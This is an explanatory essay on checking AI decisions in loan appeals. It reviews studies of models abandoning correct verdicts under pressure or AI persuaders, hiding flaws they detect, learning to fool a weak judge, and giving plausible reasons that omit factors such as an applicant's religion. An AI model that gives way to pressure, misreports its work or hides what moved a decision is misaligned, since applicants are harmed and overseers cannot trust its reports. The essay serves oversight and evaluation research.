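For Marta's appeal, the bank should open a new conversation and put the corrected file and the closing statement in the user's message. It should leave out the refusal, the reasons for it, and Marta's disagreement, because Gemma overreacted to opposing opinions when its own answer was hidden. The model would then decide the application as if for the first time. This costs a little more than asking a follow-up question in the old conversation, where the system can reuse text it has already processed, but the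 expense is trivial compared with the harm of a wrong refusal.

A decision from scratch may not answer Marta's appeal if she objected to a particular reason in the refusal letter. To respond to that objection, the bank can paste it and the letter into another new conversation, without saying who wrote the letter, and ask whether the file supports each of the letter's statements.

If the fresh decision differs from the refusal, the bank should give both to a human reviewer, along with the inputs that changed, rather than ask the model to choose between them. In Marta's case, the reviewer would see a refusal at 50 percent, an approval at 35 percent, and a car loan of 450 euros a month that appears in only one calculation.

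## Experiments on whether models give way to unfounded challenges

Marta supports her appeal with a document. Jonas insists to the bank that its figure cannot be right but sends no evidence, and his debts really do take up half his income. The system should keep refusing him, even if he repeats his objection ten more times.

Early chatbots often gave way to unfounded challenges. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (Wang, Yue and Sun, 2023) found that ChatGPT often dropped correct answers when challenged, even with absurd arguments. In the FlipFlop experiment (Laban et al., 2023), accuracy dropped by 5 to 25 percent after a single "Are you sure?". Other early research attributed this behavior partly to training with human ratings, which rewarded models for giving in.

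### Nine models under growing pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a report by researchers at Meta, tested nine newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as judges. The models decided, for example, whether a chatbot's reply was safe, whether a statement was toxic, or whether an AI had written a passage. Half of the 14 judging tasks offered two verdicts, such as safe and unsafe. The other half used a five-point scale, where a verdict counted as changed if it moved at least two points.

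The researchers first measured how often verdicts change for no reason. They repeated the request, added a string of random characters, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Depending on the model, 2 to 9 percent of verdicts changed.

They then challenged every verdict, right or wrong. In the mildest challenge, they asked the model whether it was sure. In the second, they gave a counterargument, and in the third, they attributed one to an expert with 15 years of experience. In the fourth, they claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed and gave an argument from each. They sent each of these up to ten times in a row, and also tried a random mix. Finally, they used a second AI as a persuader, which read the model's latest reply and wrote a new argument against it. The table shows the share of verdicts that had changed after one message and after ten.

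| Challenge | Two verdicts, 1 message | Two verdicts, 10 messages | Five-point scale, 1 message | Five-point scale, 10 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Invented expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Invented reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Random mix | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
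| AI persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

Citing an invented expert added very little to the effect of a plain counterargument. Citing invented reviewers had a much larger effect, but that message also contained three arguments instead of one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reviewers from that of the extra arguments.

The report's headline figures are higher than most of these. It says verdicts changed 25 to 71 percent of the time under scripted pushback and 62 to 91 percent of the time against the persuader. The first range matches only the results from two-verdict tasks with invented reviewers; across all tasks and scripts, the rate ran from 2 to 71 percent. The second range counts a verdict as changed if at least one of three persuader models succeeded, while the table seems to give the average for a single persuader.

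The researchers also chose borderline cases. When they repeated one safety task with an ordinary sample, scripted challenges changed 12 to 20 percent of verdicts instead of 18 to 29 percent. The persuader still succeeded about 70 percent of the time, so clear cases offered little protection against it.

This matters for appeals because Jonas can have an AI write his. *Jagged Judges* mentions that someone whose post a platform removes might have an AI argue for them. When there were two possible verdicts, the persuader changed 30.5 percent of them after one message and 54.5 percent after ten. A bank that accepts one written submission per appeal, and reopens the case only for new evidence, would take away much of the advantage of sending repeated messages. Marta would lose nothing, because her closing statement fits in one message.

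The three judges that ran with reasoning switched on kept 79 to 81 percent of their verdicts on average, while the other six kept 42 to 70 percent. Grok-4.1 kept 81 percent with reasoning and 65 percent without it. Nine models are too few to prove that reasoning was the cause, but *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also found that written-out reasoning makes models less likely to give way, and that it protects correct answers more than wrong ones.

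### Which verdicts are unstable

Disagreement among the nine models before any challenge was the best predictor of changed verdicts. The smaller the majority for a verdict, the more often judges later changed it, with an average correlation of 0.59 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Asking a single model the same question repeatedly gave a weaker correlation of 0.42, and swapping the order of the arguments gave 0.37.

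Part of the instability comes from the cases themselves. On one safety task, the invented reviewers changed 27 percent of two-option verdicts on items where human annotators had agreed unanimously and 37 percent on items where the annotators had split two to one.

A bank could use this by running Jonas's file through several companies' models before anyone reads his appeal. If nearly all of them refuse him and the bank's own model then approves him after a long argument, a human reviewer should find out what changed its decision. Agreement among the models wouldn't prove the refusal right, since all nine would probably refuse Marta too while her file listed the old car loan.

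### When reconsidering does more harm than good

*Jagged Judges* found that most changes moved away from the right answer in the five of its six collections of cases where the right answer was known. These made up 56 to 63 percent of changes under the scripted challenges and 70 percent against the persuader, and the rest were corrections. Corrections clearly outnumbered changes away from the right answer in only 3 of 60 combinations of task and challenge.

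These shares alone don't support the report's conclusion that the judges' sycophancy overpowers their ability to reassess a case. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 verdicts right and, when challenged, changes 8 percent of the right ones and corrects 16 percent of the wrong ones. It changes six right verdicts and four wrong ones, so 60 percent of its changes are corrupting. This happens because it started with three times as many right verdicts as wrong ones, even though it was twice as likely to change a wrong one.

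The same problem affects any appeal stage, and Lee's formula for bare challenges measures it. With *e* as the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, and *c* and *k* again as the shares of wrong and right decisions that the system changes, accuracy changes by

*e*·*c* − (1 − *e*)·*k*

If *e* is 0.2, *c* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.2, then 20 of every 100 appealed decisions are wrong and the system repairs 10 of them. It also spoils 16 of the 80 that were right. Accuracy falls by 6 points, from 80 to 74 percent, even though the system is much better at spotting mistakes than a coin toss. The stage breaks even when

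*e* = *k* / (*c* + *k*) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29

so at least 29 percent of the appealed decisions would have to be wrong before this system did any good.

*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) provides the counts needed to calculate this for four models. In its Certainty Robustness Benchmark, each model answered 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and then received either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", with no other information.

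| Model | Challenge | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Break-even *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | "Are you sure?" | 7 of 31 | 2 of 169 | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "You are wrong!" | 11 of 31 | 14 of 169 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Are you sure?" | 10 of 69 | 9 of 131 | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "You are wrong!" | 11 of 69 | 93 of 131 | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | "Are you sure?" | 6 of 67 | 72 of 133 | 86% |
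| GPT-5.2 | "You are wrong!" | 11 of 67 | 30 of 133 | 58% |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Are you sure?" | 12 of 127 | 6 of 73 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | "You are wrong!" | 18 of 127 | 14 of 73 | 58% |

If people just asked whether the model was sure, Gemini 3 Pro would improve an appeal stage in which only one decision in ten was wrong, while GPT-5.2 would make almost any appeal stage worse. Wording also affected models in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept its answers when asked that question but often abandoned them when flatly contradicted, whereas GPT-5.2 held up better when contradicted. A bank therefore can't assume that a test of one phrase applies to others. Some of the counts are small, and newer models may behave differently.

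The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which a bank wouldn't. Its lending threshold of 0.70 implied that an unpaid loan is 7/3 times as bad as a missed good customer. Weighting spoiled refusals by that ratio raises the break-even point in the first example from 29 to 48 percent. For a suspended driver, the worse mistake might be wrongly keeping the suspension. If that is three times as bad as wrongly reinstating a driver, the break-even point falls to about 12 percent.

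### Why nobody knows how many appeals are justified

A bank can estimate *c* and *k* by testing its system on old cases with known answers, but *e* depends on who chooses to appeal. People who have a closing statement are more likely to appeal than people who don't, which raises *e*. Free appeals also attract people who have no case, which lowers it. The error rate among all the bank's refusals is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate among the appealed ones.

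The overturn rate, the share of decided appeals in which the original decision changes, doesn't reveal *e* either. In the example above, the system overturns 10 wrong decisions and 16 right ones, or 26 percent. A system that overturned every wrong decision and no right ones would have the same rate if 26 percent of the appealed decisions were wrong. The bank couldn't distinguish the two systems by their overturn rates, even though the first introduces more errors than it corrects.

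In *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025), language models graded about 850 exam papers in a university programming course and then reviewed 185 appeals from students. They changed 137 of the grades, or 74 percent, and the average appealed grade rose from 21.6 to 34.4 out of 100. The original grading may have been poor, or the reviewing model may have given marks to almost anyone who appealed. The study reports no independent check of the new grades. Such a check would have been difficult, because two human graders who marked one question on the same 30 exam papers gave averages of 6.8 and 9.0 points.

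The bank could estimate *e* by having independent reviewers decide a random sample of appealed cases from scratch. The sample would have to include appeals that failed, and the reviewers shouldn't see the original decision or the outcome of the appeal.

### Good reasons and mere pressure

A system that changes its decisions only for good reasons would have a high *c* and a low *k*. Marta's closing statement is a good reason because it adds a new fact. She could also point to a fair lending rule the system had overlooked, or show that it had reasoned wrongly, for instance by dividing her yearly debt payments by her monthly income. These reasons would be just as strong if a stranger gave them once, in a neutral tone. Jonas's message would lose all its force if delivered that way, because it contains only his disagreement.

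Claims about other people's opinions are harder to classify. If three independent reviewers really had disagreed with a verdict, that would be a good reason to be less confident in it. The models in *Jagged Judges* couldn't check whether the reviewers existed, so some of the changes may reflect credulity rather than sycophancy. A bank can deal with this by verifying such claims before passing them to the model.

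Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested separately how four small open models respond to pressure and to evidence. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", the models abandoned 17 to 74 percent of their right answers on average. When a reference note supported the right answer, they corrected 54 to 64 percent of their wrong ones. When the same note was presented as the user's opinion, introduced by "I think", they corrected only 40 to 56 percent. Some caution about an interested party's claims is reasonable, but it also means Marta might do worse if she types out the content of her closing statement than if the bank enters it as a document.

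An appellant may also send useful evidence and argue for a wrong conclusion in the same message. A study by He and colleagues tested this with questions where the model's original answer, the user's claim and a supplied passage all differed. Without any intervention, one model followed the passage in 44.0 percent of cases and the user's claim in 22.5 percent. But the passages were deliberately false and the test counted following them as correct, so a model could get a perfect score and still accept a forged closing statement.

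### Whether better arguments work better

*Jagged Judges* varies the kind of pressure rather than the quality of an argument. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) presents the same wrong answer as a bare statement, a belief, a firm conviction, an expert's view or a general consensus.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, came closest to testing argument quality. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged each answer with another model's answer. The challenge included all of the other model's reasoning, about half of it, or none. In another version, the model received both answers in one message and picked the better one. Roughly half of the original answers were wrong by design, which is probably far more than in most appeals. The last two columns below therefore apply their average rates to two values of *e*.

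| How the model received the other answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy if *e* = 0.5 | Change in accuracy if *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own | 55.7% | 31.1% | +12 points | −14 points |
| Challenge with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | +11 points | −23 points |
| Formal challenge, answer only | 31.7% | 16.4% | +8 points | −7 points |
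| "The answer should be C" | 92.9% | 75.7% | +9 points | −42 points |

Challenges with full reasoning made the models correct more mistakes but also abandon more right answers. A confident assertion with no reasoning changed the most answers, both right and wrong. Side-by-side comparison looks best when half the answers are wrong. When only a fifth are wrong, every method lowers accuracy, and the formal challenge without reasons lowers it least because the models mostly ignored it.

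Kim and Khashabi also had another model score the reasoning on both sides for 319 challenges. The challenge's reasoning scored 0.9 points higher than the original on a 25-point scale when the challenge succeeded, and 2.6 points lower when it failed. The quality of the reasoning evidently had some influence, but the researchers didn't control it, and sound reasoning tends to accompany right answers. In another version, the challenge identified the first point where the two lines of reasoning diverged, much as an appellant might point to an error of inference. The models corrected 58.8 percent of wrong answers and abandoned 38.1 percent of right ones, so identifying that point didn't help them tell good challenges from bad.

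None of these experiments tests a model on the same case with both a sound argument and a flawed one of equal length and tone. A bank could build such a test from old appeals. It could take a letter in which an applicant correctly states that a loan is paid off, and write a second version that makes the same claim about a loan the applicant is still paying.

Scripted challenges also leave out much of what happens in an appeal. A fixed message can't answer the reasons in a refusal letter or withdraw a mistaken point. The AI persuader could respond to the judge, but it had no private knowledge of the case and was told to win. Marta, by contrast, knows that she paid off the car in the spring, which nobody could have worked out from her file. The experiments also include challenges to every verdict, while people rarely appeal decisions in their favour, so only the figures for refusals are useful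 to a lender.

### Confidence as a guide

A model could resist pressure by defending the answers it is sure of and reconsidering the rest. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* calls a model belief-consistent if, on average, it gives way no more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. A model can meet this standard whether it changes its answers often or almost never.

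*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models were more likely to keep an answer under challenge when they were more confident in it. The researchers sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence, challenged them, and scored how consistently the model kept more of its answers in the more confident groups. A score of 1 means it always kept more, and −1 means it always kept fewer. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.44. The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, where it was most likely to drop the answers it was most confident about. Telling models to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about the others helped modestly.

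Even a perfectly consistent model will defend its mistakes if it is confident about them. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that the confidence of reasoning models barely predicted whether they were right, with a correlation of 0.07. Saadat and Nemzer asked each model for its confidence from 1 to 100, then added that number to its score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13,795, which they took as a sign that its confidence matched its accuracy. But it got 169 answers right and 31 wrong, so it would have scored 13,800 by giving a confidence of 100 every time.

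Changes in a model's stated confidence may be more useful than its level for predicting whether the model will give way. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that eventually gave way started with an average stated confidence of 4.2 out of 5, which then fell with each round of persuasion. If a bank's model becomes less sure of its decision about Jonas with every message and his file hasn't changed, the bank should end the exchange and send the case to a person.

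### Clinging and giving way

These results are compatible with the evidence that models cling to answers they can see. Tests of clinging measure the effect of showing a model its earlier answer, while tests of giving way measure the effect of challenging an answer that is already visible. Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in the same models. Gemma was less likely to change its answer when it could see it, but it still often gave way to opposing advice.

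Which tendency is stronger probably depends on who objects and how. Gemma received advice from another language model with a stated accuracy, whereas a user simply told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it was wrong, and it abandoned 71 percent of its right answers. The same bank model could therefore overlook a closing statement that Marta attaches without comment, yet give in to Jonas when he complains forcefully without attaching anything.

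Moving the dispute out of the conversation reduces both risks, but not by enough. In Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side comparison, the model chose the wrong answer over its own right one 31 percent of the time, even though nobody was pressing it to agree. If the model reverses a refusal without naming a new fact, an overlooked rule or a specific error, a human reviewer should check the reversal before the bank pays out the loan.

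## Experiments on whether models can state the case against themselves

A reviewer checking a reversal or refusal could start by asking the model what might be wrong with its decision. For Marta's refusal, a useful list of weaknesses would begin with the car loan, because her closing statement contradicts the file. A less useful list might mention only that incomes can change. If the list is short, the reviewer can't tell whether the decision is sound or the model left something out.

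### Producing, recognising and describing flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to measure such omissions in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a language model to summarise part of a text, judge whether a summary contained a flaw, and describe the flaw. Because one model learned all three tasks, if it could recognise a flaw in one task, it should have been able to do so in the others.

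They compared the three abilities by measuring how good an answer each one leads to:

- Producing: the model writes one answer, and people rate it.
- Recognising: the model writes two answers and judges how likely each is to be flawed. People rate the one it judges less likely to be flawed.
- Describing: the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A human checks the critiques, and people rate the answer with the less serious valid criticism.

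If a model's own choices between answers are right more often than the choices people make using its critiques, the model can detect flaws that its critiques don't convey. Suppose a bank's model writes two draft decisions for each of 100 applications. A draft picked at random is right for 70 applications, the draft the model prefers is right for 80, and the draft a clerk prefers after checking the model's critiques is right for 74. The gap between recognising flaws and describing them is then 80 − 74 = 6 percentage points.

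Saunders and colleagues found that a model's own judgments did better than its critiques on summaries and logic puzzles, but worse on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions. On summaries, the gap was about as large for the more capable models as for the less capable ones. It may be an underestimate, because a human discards the false criticisms, so the model can offer ones it has little confidence in without penalty.

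A gap doesn't prove that the model is hiding anything. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a particular writer's style and guess that the summary is flawed without being able to name a flaw. A bank's model might similarly rate a refusal as doubtful because it resembles refusals that clerks often reversed, but be unable to say which figure is wrong.

The critiques still helped people find flaws. In one experiment, writers deliberately hid a flaw in each summary, and reviewers looked for problems. The reviewers found the hidden flaw 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent of the time with up to eight critiques from the model. The writers considered 73 percent of the reviewers' criticisms valid without the model's help and 71 percent valid with it.

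### Critics trained to find faults

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and then ranked several critiques of the code. Because they had planted the bugs, they knew at least one serious problem that a good critique should mention.

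CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code containing mistakes made by ChatGPT, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than humans did. Critiques that listed more problems included more real bugs but also more false ones.

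Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT did better on this trade-off. When the contractor edited or deleted comments in CriticGPT's critique, the revised critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone and contained fewer invented ones. In an appeal, a list of twelve weaknesses is more likely than a list of three to include Marta's car loan, but the reviewer needs time to discard the rest.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first human rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater agreed in 24 percent of cases that it seriously lowered the answer's quality. Second raters who saw no critique found such a problem in only 6 percent of the "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24 percent figure covers only answers in which the critic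 had reported a problem. About three in four of those reports didn't reveal a serious flaw.

### Flaws that models detect but leave out

Newer models can still often recognise a flaw that they don't report. *DistressBench* (2026) tests replies to people in crisis against a list of criteria. When a model failed a criterion, researchers checked whether it could identify a reply that met the criterion and whether it considered that reply better. Only 4.1 percent of the weighted failures were cases where the model couldn't identify the reply. In 85.0 percent, the model identified the reply once it knew the criterion but didn't consider that reply better.

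This suggests asking narrow questions that set the standard, such as "Does the applicant still owe every debt in this total?" A broad question like "Is anything wrong with this refusal?" leaves the model to choose one. But even a correct description of the flaw may not lead to a better answer. When the researchers told models what was missing, the rewritten reply met the criterion only 53.2 percent of the time.

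A model's written reasoning can also identify a flaw that its answer leaves out. *RPCBench* (2026) tested models on recommendation requests that contain a false premise. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses, the reasoning identified the problem but the final answer didn't mention it. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in requests that combine text and images. Both studies concern flaws in what the user supplied, not in the model's earlier answer. They are still close to Marta's case, since a file that lists a car loan next to proof of its final payment is a flawed input.

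Models sometimes correct an error without reporting it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted mistakes in models' reasoning and found that the models could reach the right final answer without mentioning the mistake. If the bank's model silently leaves out the car loan and approves Marta, the wrong entry still stays in her file for the next decision.

Asking a model in general terms about its faults reveals even less. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions of their behaviour in a described situation had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, and the models understated harmful behaviour. A reviewer should therefore ask the model about the specific file rather than whether it tends to be unfair to people like Marta.

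### Confessions

Another approach is to train a model to report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a second output, called a confession, that a model writes after its main answer. In it, the model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

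During training, OpenAI scores the main answer for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, and a separate model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a failure doesn't lower the main answer's score, so the model has no incentive to hide it. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, and the first count was wrong. Its confession listed the instruction as not followed.

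OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4 percent of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all test cases, but a reviewer needs to know what share of its violations the model failed to admit. That share would be about 9 percent if the model broke instructions in 50 of every 100 cases, and 44 percent if it broke them in only 10.

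OpenAI also deliberately trained a model with a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to get high scores for worse answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI thinks this happened because a truthful account is usually easier to write than a false one that satisfies the judge.

Confessions are of limited use in appeals mainly because a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't detected. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed admissions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't recognise its mistake. When the bank's model first refused Marta, it added up the debts on file and compared them with the limit, as instructed, so an honest confession would report full compliance. A confession would be more useful if the model had skipped an attachment, or had approved Jonas after his complaint even though its instructions required new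 evidence.

Models can also admit to things they didn't do. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained them to have. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four such traits when answering 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5 percent for two Qwen models. Some of these admissions may have been accurate, since one of the traits was inventing citations, which models can do without special training. Even so, a bank shouldn't reverse a decision only because its model says it was biased.

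OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept. Later work has tried to separate the reporter further from the model it reports on. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), the honest reporter consists of extra weights that are switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter can't change how the model makes decisions.

### Whether stated reasons reveal what moved a decision

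A model's stated reasons for a refusal can omit factors that affected the decision, though a reviewer might trust them more than the model's list of weaknesses. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such omissions in loan, hiring and university admission decisions. They gave a model two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion. For the pairs in which the decision changed, they checked whether the model's reasons cited that difference. A factor counted as unmentioned if it had a statistically significant effect and the reasons cited it in no more than 30 percent of these pairs.

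Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loan applications when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, or about 93 more among 2,500. When the decision changed between the two versions of an application, the model cited religion in its reasons for only 12.4 percent of the pairs. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive obstacle in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A rejected applicant would have seen a plausible explanation about debt.

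The effect is small, the applications were synthetic, and Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model. In many other combinations of model and factor, the stated reasons included the factor that had changed the decision. But the example shows why a reviewer can't detect this kind of influence by reading one refusal carefully, since each explanation makes sense on its own.

Stated reasons can still help people predict a model's decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helped other models predict what it would do in similar cases. The explanations helped for every model tested, and those from the best models reduced wrong predictions by about a third.

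A reviewer can also test a particular reason. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes training models for self-consistency, describes changing the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checking whether the decision changes as that reasoning implies. If the bank's model cites Marta's debt ratio as the reason for refusing her, the clerk can change the ratio to 35 percent and run the application again. If the model still refuses, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. If it approves, the ratio did matter, but an unmentioned factor may have mattered too.

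Banks can't simply look up how reliable a model's reasons are. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for this, and Anthropic and OpenAI measure it differently.

### Past cases in the prompt

Some of the unmentioned influence comes from material the organisation adds. A decision system may search for similar past cases and put them in the prompt next to the policy. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited this practice in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, using requests such as refunds, warranty repairs and insurance claims.

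The researchers selected 65 borderline requests that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some runs and denied on others. For each request, they wrote near-copies with facts that clearly called for approval or denial, and showed the model three at a time as past cases. They then changed either the facts of these past cases or the decisions recorded for them.

In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after about ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six runs when it saw no past cases. When it saw three weaker complaints marked as denied, it approved none of six. When the researchers changed only those marks to "approve", it approved all six. In one of those six runs, it explained that advertised hot water was an amenity that did not function, and cited the policy. A reviewer could not tell from that explanation that the marks on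 the three other cases had made the difference.

The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the 65 requests. Without past cases, it approved 51.5 percent.

| Decisions recorded on the past cases | Past facts call for approval | Past facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| All "approve" | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| All "deny" | 6.4% | 32.1% |

The average effect of changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" is

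[(40.0 − 6.4) + (76.7 − 32.1)] / 2 = 39.1 percentage points

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were recorded, DeepSeek's approval rate was about 24 points lower if the past cases had strong claims than if they had weak ones. Having only ten minutes of hot water may seem a minor inconvenience compared with a past case in which the guest had none.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions. The researchers detected no such effect for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6.1 Sol moved slightly away from the recorded decisions in one version of the test. But the facts of the past cases affected all six Claude and GPT models, by 13 to 41 points, so using a larger model doesn't solve the whole problem.

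Warning the model about past decisions didn't eliminate the effect either. In a separate run, telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced its 39.0-point effect to 21.8 points, and telling it not to rely on them reduced the effect to 29.1. Even correct past decisions could do harm. Opus and Sol agreed with a panel of human annotators about 20 and 15 points less often, respectively, when they saw retrieved cases with the right decisions than when they saw none.

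These figures probably overstate the effect in an ordinary case, because the requests were close calls and the past cases were almost identical to them. When Yao and colleagues used near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell to 6.3 points, which could have been chance. Jonas's application is a close call, at 0.69 against a threshold of 0.70, but Marta's is not once her file is correct.

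The audit suggests what Jonas's reviewer should receive about the material in the prompt:

- the past cases themselves, with the decision recorded for each
- whether anyone later overturned those decisions
- how the system selected the cases
- the results of several new runs without them

The bank also has to update its records after a successful appeal. If it approves Marta but leaves her application in the store as a refusal, that mistake may count against the next applicant with similar debts.

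### A second AI reviewer

When a model's account of its own decision is incomplete, asking another model helps only if the second model makes different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. All four rated the same student essays, chatbot replies and other texts.

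The sample consisted of Jev's 12 most confident wrong answers from each of seven sets of ratings, 84 in all. Each of the three language models had also judged these items, which gave 252 verdicts. Of these, 242 (96.0 percent) matched Jev's wrong answer.

Some of this agreement would occur anyway, because judges who are generally strict will often give the same low rating. To estimate how much, the researchers counted how often each language model gave that wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and the same correct rating. From these counts, they expected agreement on 50.3 percent of the 252 verdicts, or about 127. With more expensive models from the same companies, agreement was still 94.8 percent. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, it was 86.5 percent, against an expected 47.9 percent.

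The sample contains only Jev's most confident errors, so it shows the problem at its worst. Among all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated its answer 19 to 34 points more often than expected on six sets and about 9 points more often on the seventh. In the six sets that had several human raters per item, the raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident errors, so the language models may sometimes have repeated a rating that a reasonable person would defend.

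Still, a bank that sends only uncertain decisions for review is least likely to catch confident errors. The result concerns ratings of texts and may not apply to loan decisions.

Second reviewers can also introduce new errors. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a weak model that rejected a correct answer of 17 to a geometry problem, raising a specific but wrong objection. The first model then changed its answer to 7. The weakest reviewers often restated the first model's reasoning in polished language and declared it correct. A busy clerk could mistake either kind of review for a thorough one.

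AI reviewers seem to add more when they work alongside people than alongside each other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared reviews of scientific papers, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, versus 3.4 percent for two humans and 5.1 percent for a human and an AI. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 percent were correct. Adding one AI critic to a human reviewer may therefore produce new criticisms, while a third or fourth AI critic is more likely to repeat criticisms already made.

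### Reconsidering after a written analysis of bias

A model can also analyse its own judgment before making it final. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, had three models choose between two answers, analyse in writing whether a particular bias had influenced the choice, and then choose again. They tested seven biases, including preferences for longer answers and more confident wording. The second choices were better in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, by up to 15 percentage points.

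The analysis worked less well on fake authority, where the wrong answer cited invented studies or institutions. Claude Opus 4.6 initially chose the wrong answer in 106 of 500 cases and corrected only 28 of them after the analysis. A warning about this bias before the first choice fixed 62. In its written analysis, the model typically recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still called its judgment unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

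This gives a bank a reason to put the warning in the original instructions. If Jonas attaches a letter from an invented credit expert, the model should already have an instruction to disregard titles and check the figures. The bank doesn't need to predict every bias, since asking about "any systematic bias" also helped in most cases. But on fake authority, that general question raised accuracy only from 78.8 to 80.8 percent, compared with 84.4 percent when the analysis named the bias.

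Yin and colleagues also described the first choice either as the model's own or as another model's, and accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points. Changing only the label is a weak test, so this result doesn't rule out self-attribution bias.

### When a model agrees with itself

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether a model deserves trust when it reaches the same conclusion twice. They had ten models produce something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answered it. The tests covered 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions.

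Because some agreement happens by chance, they adjusted the scores. If a model agrees with itself 80 percent of the time on a test where guessing would give 50 percent, its score is

(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

They then compared these scores with how often each model repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed in realistic medical cases. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for the models' medical knowledge. Much of the link came from one test, which measured whether a model would write a correct answer with incomplete reasons and then judge it consistently. Such an answer resembles medical advice that is broadly right but omits a safety warning.

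The finding is only a correlation across ten models, and it doesn't explain why the more consistent models made more mistakes. Within a single model, greater consistency on a concept didn't predict more mistakes about it. A bank therefore has no reason to prefer an inconsistent model, but it also shouldn't treat a second "refuse" from the same model as confirmation of the first.

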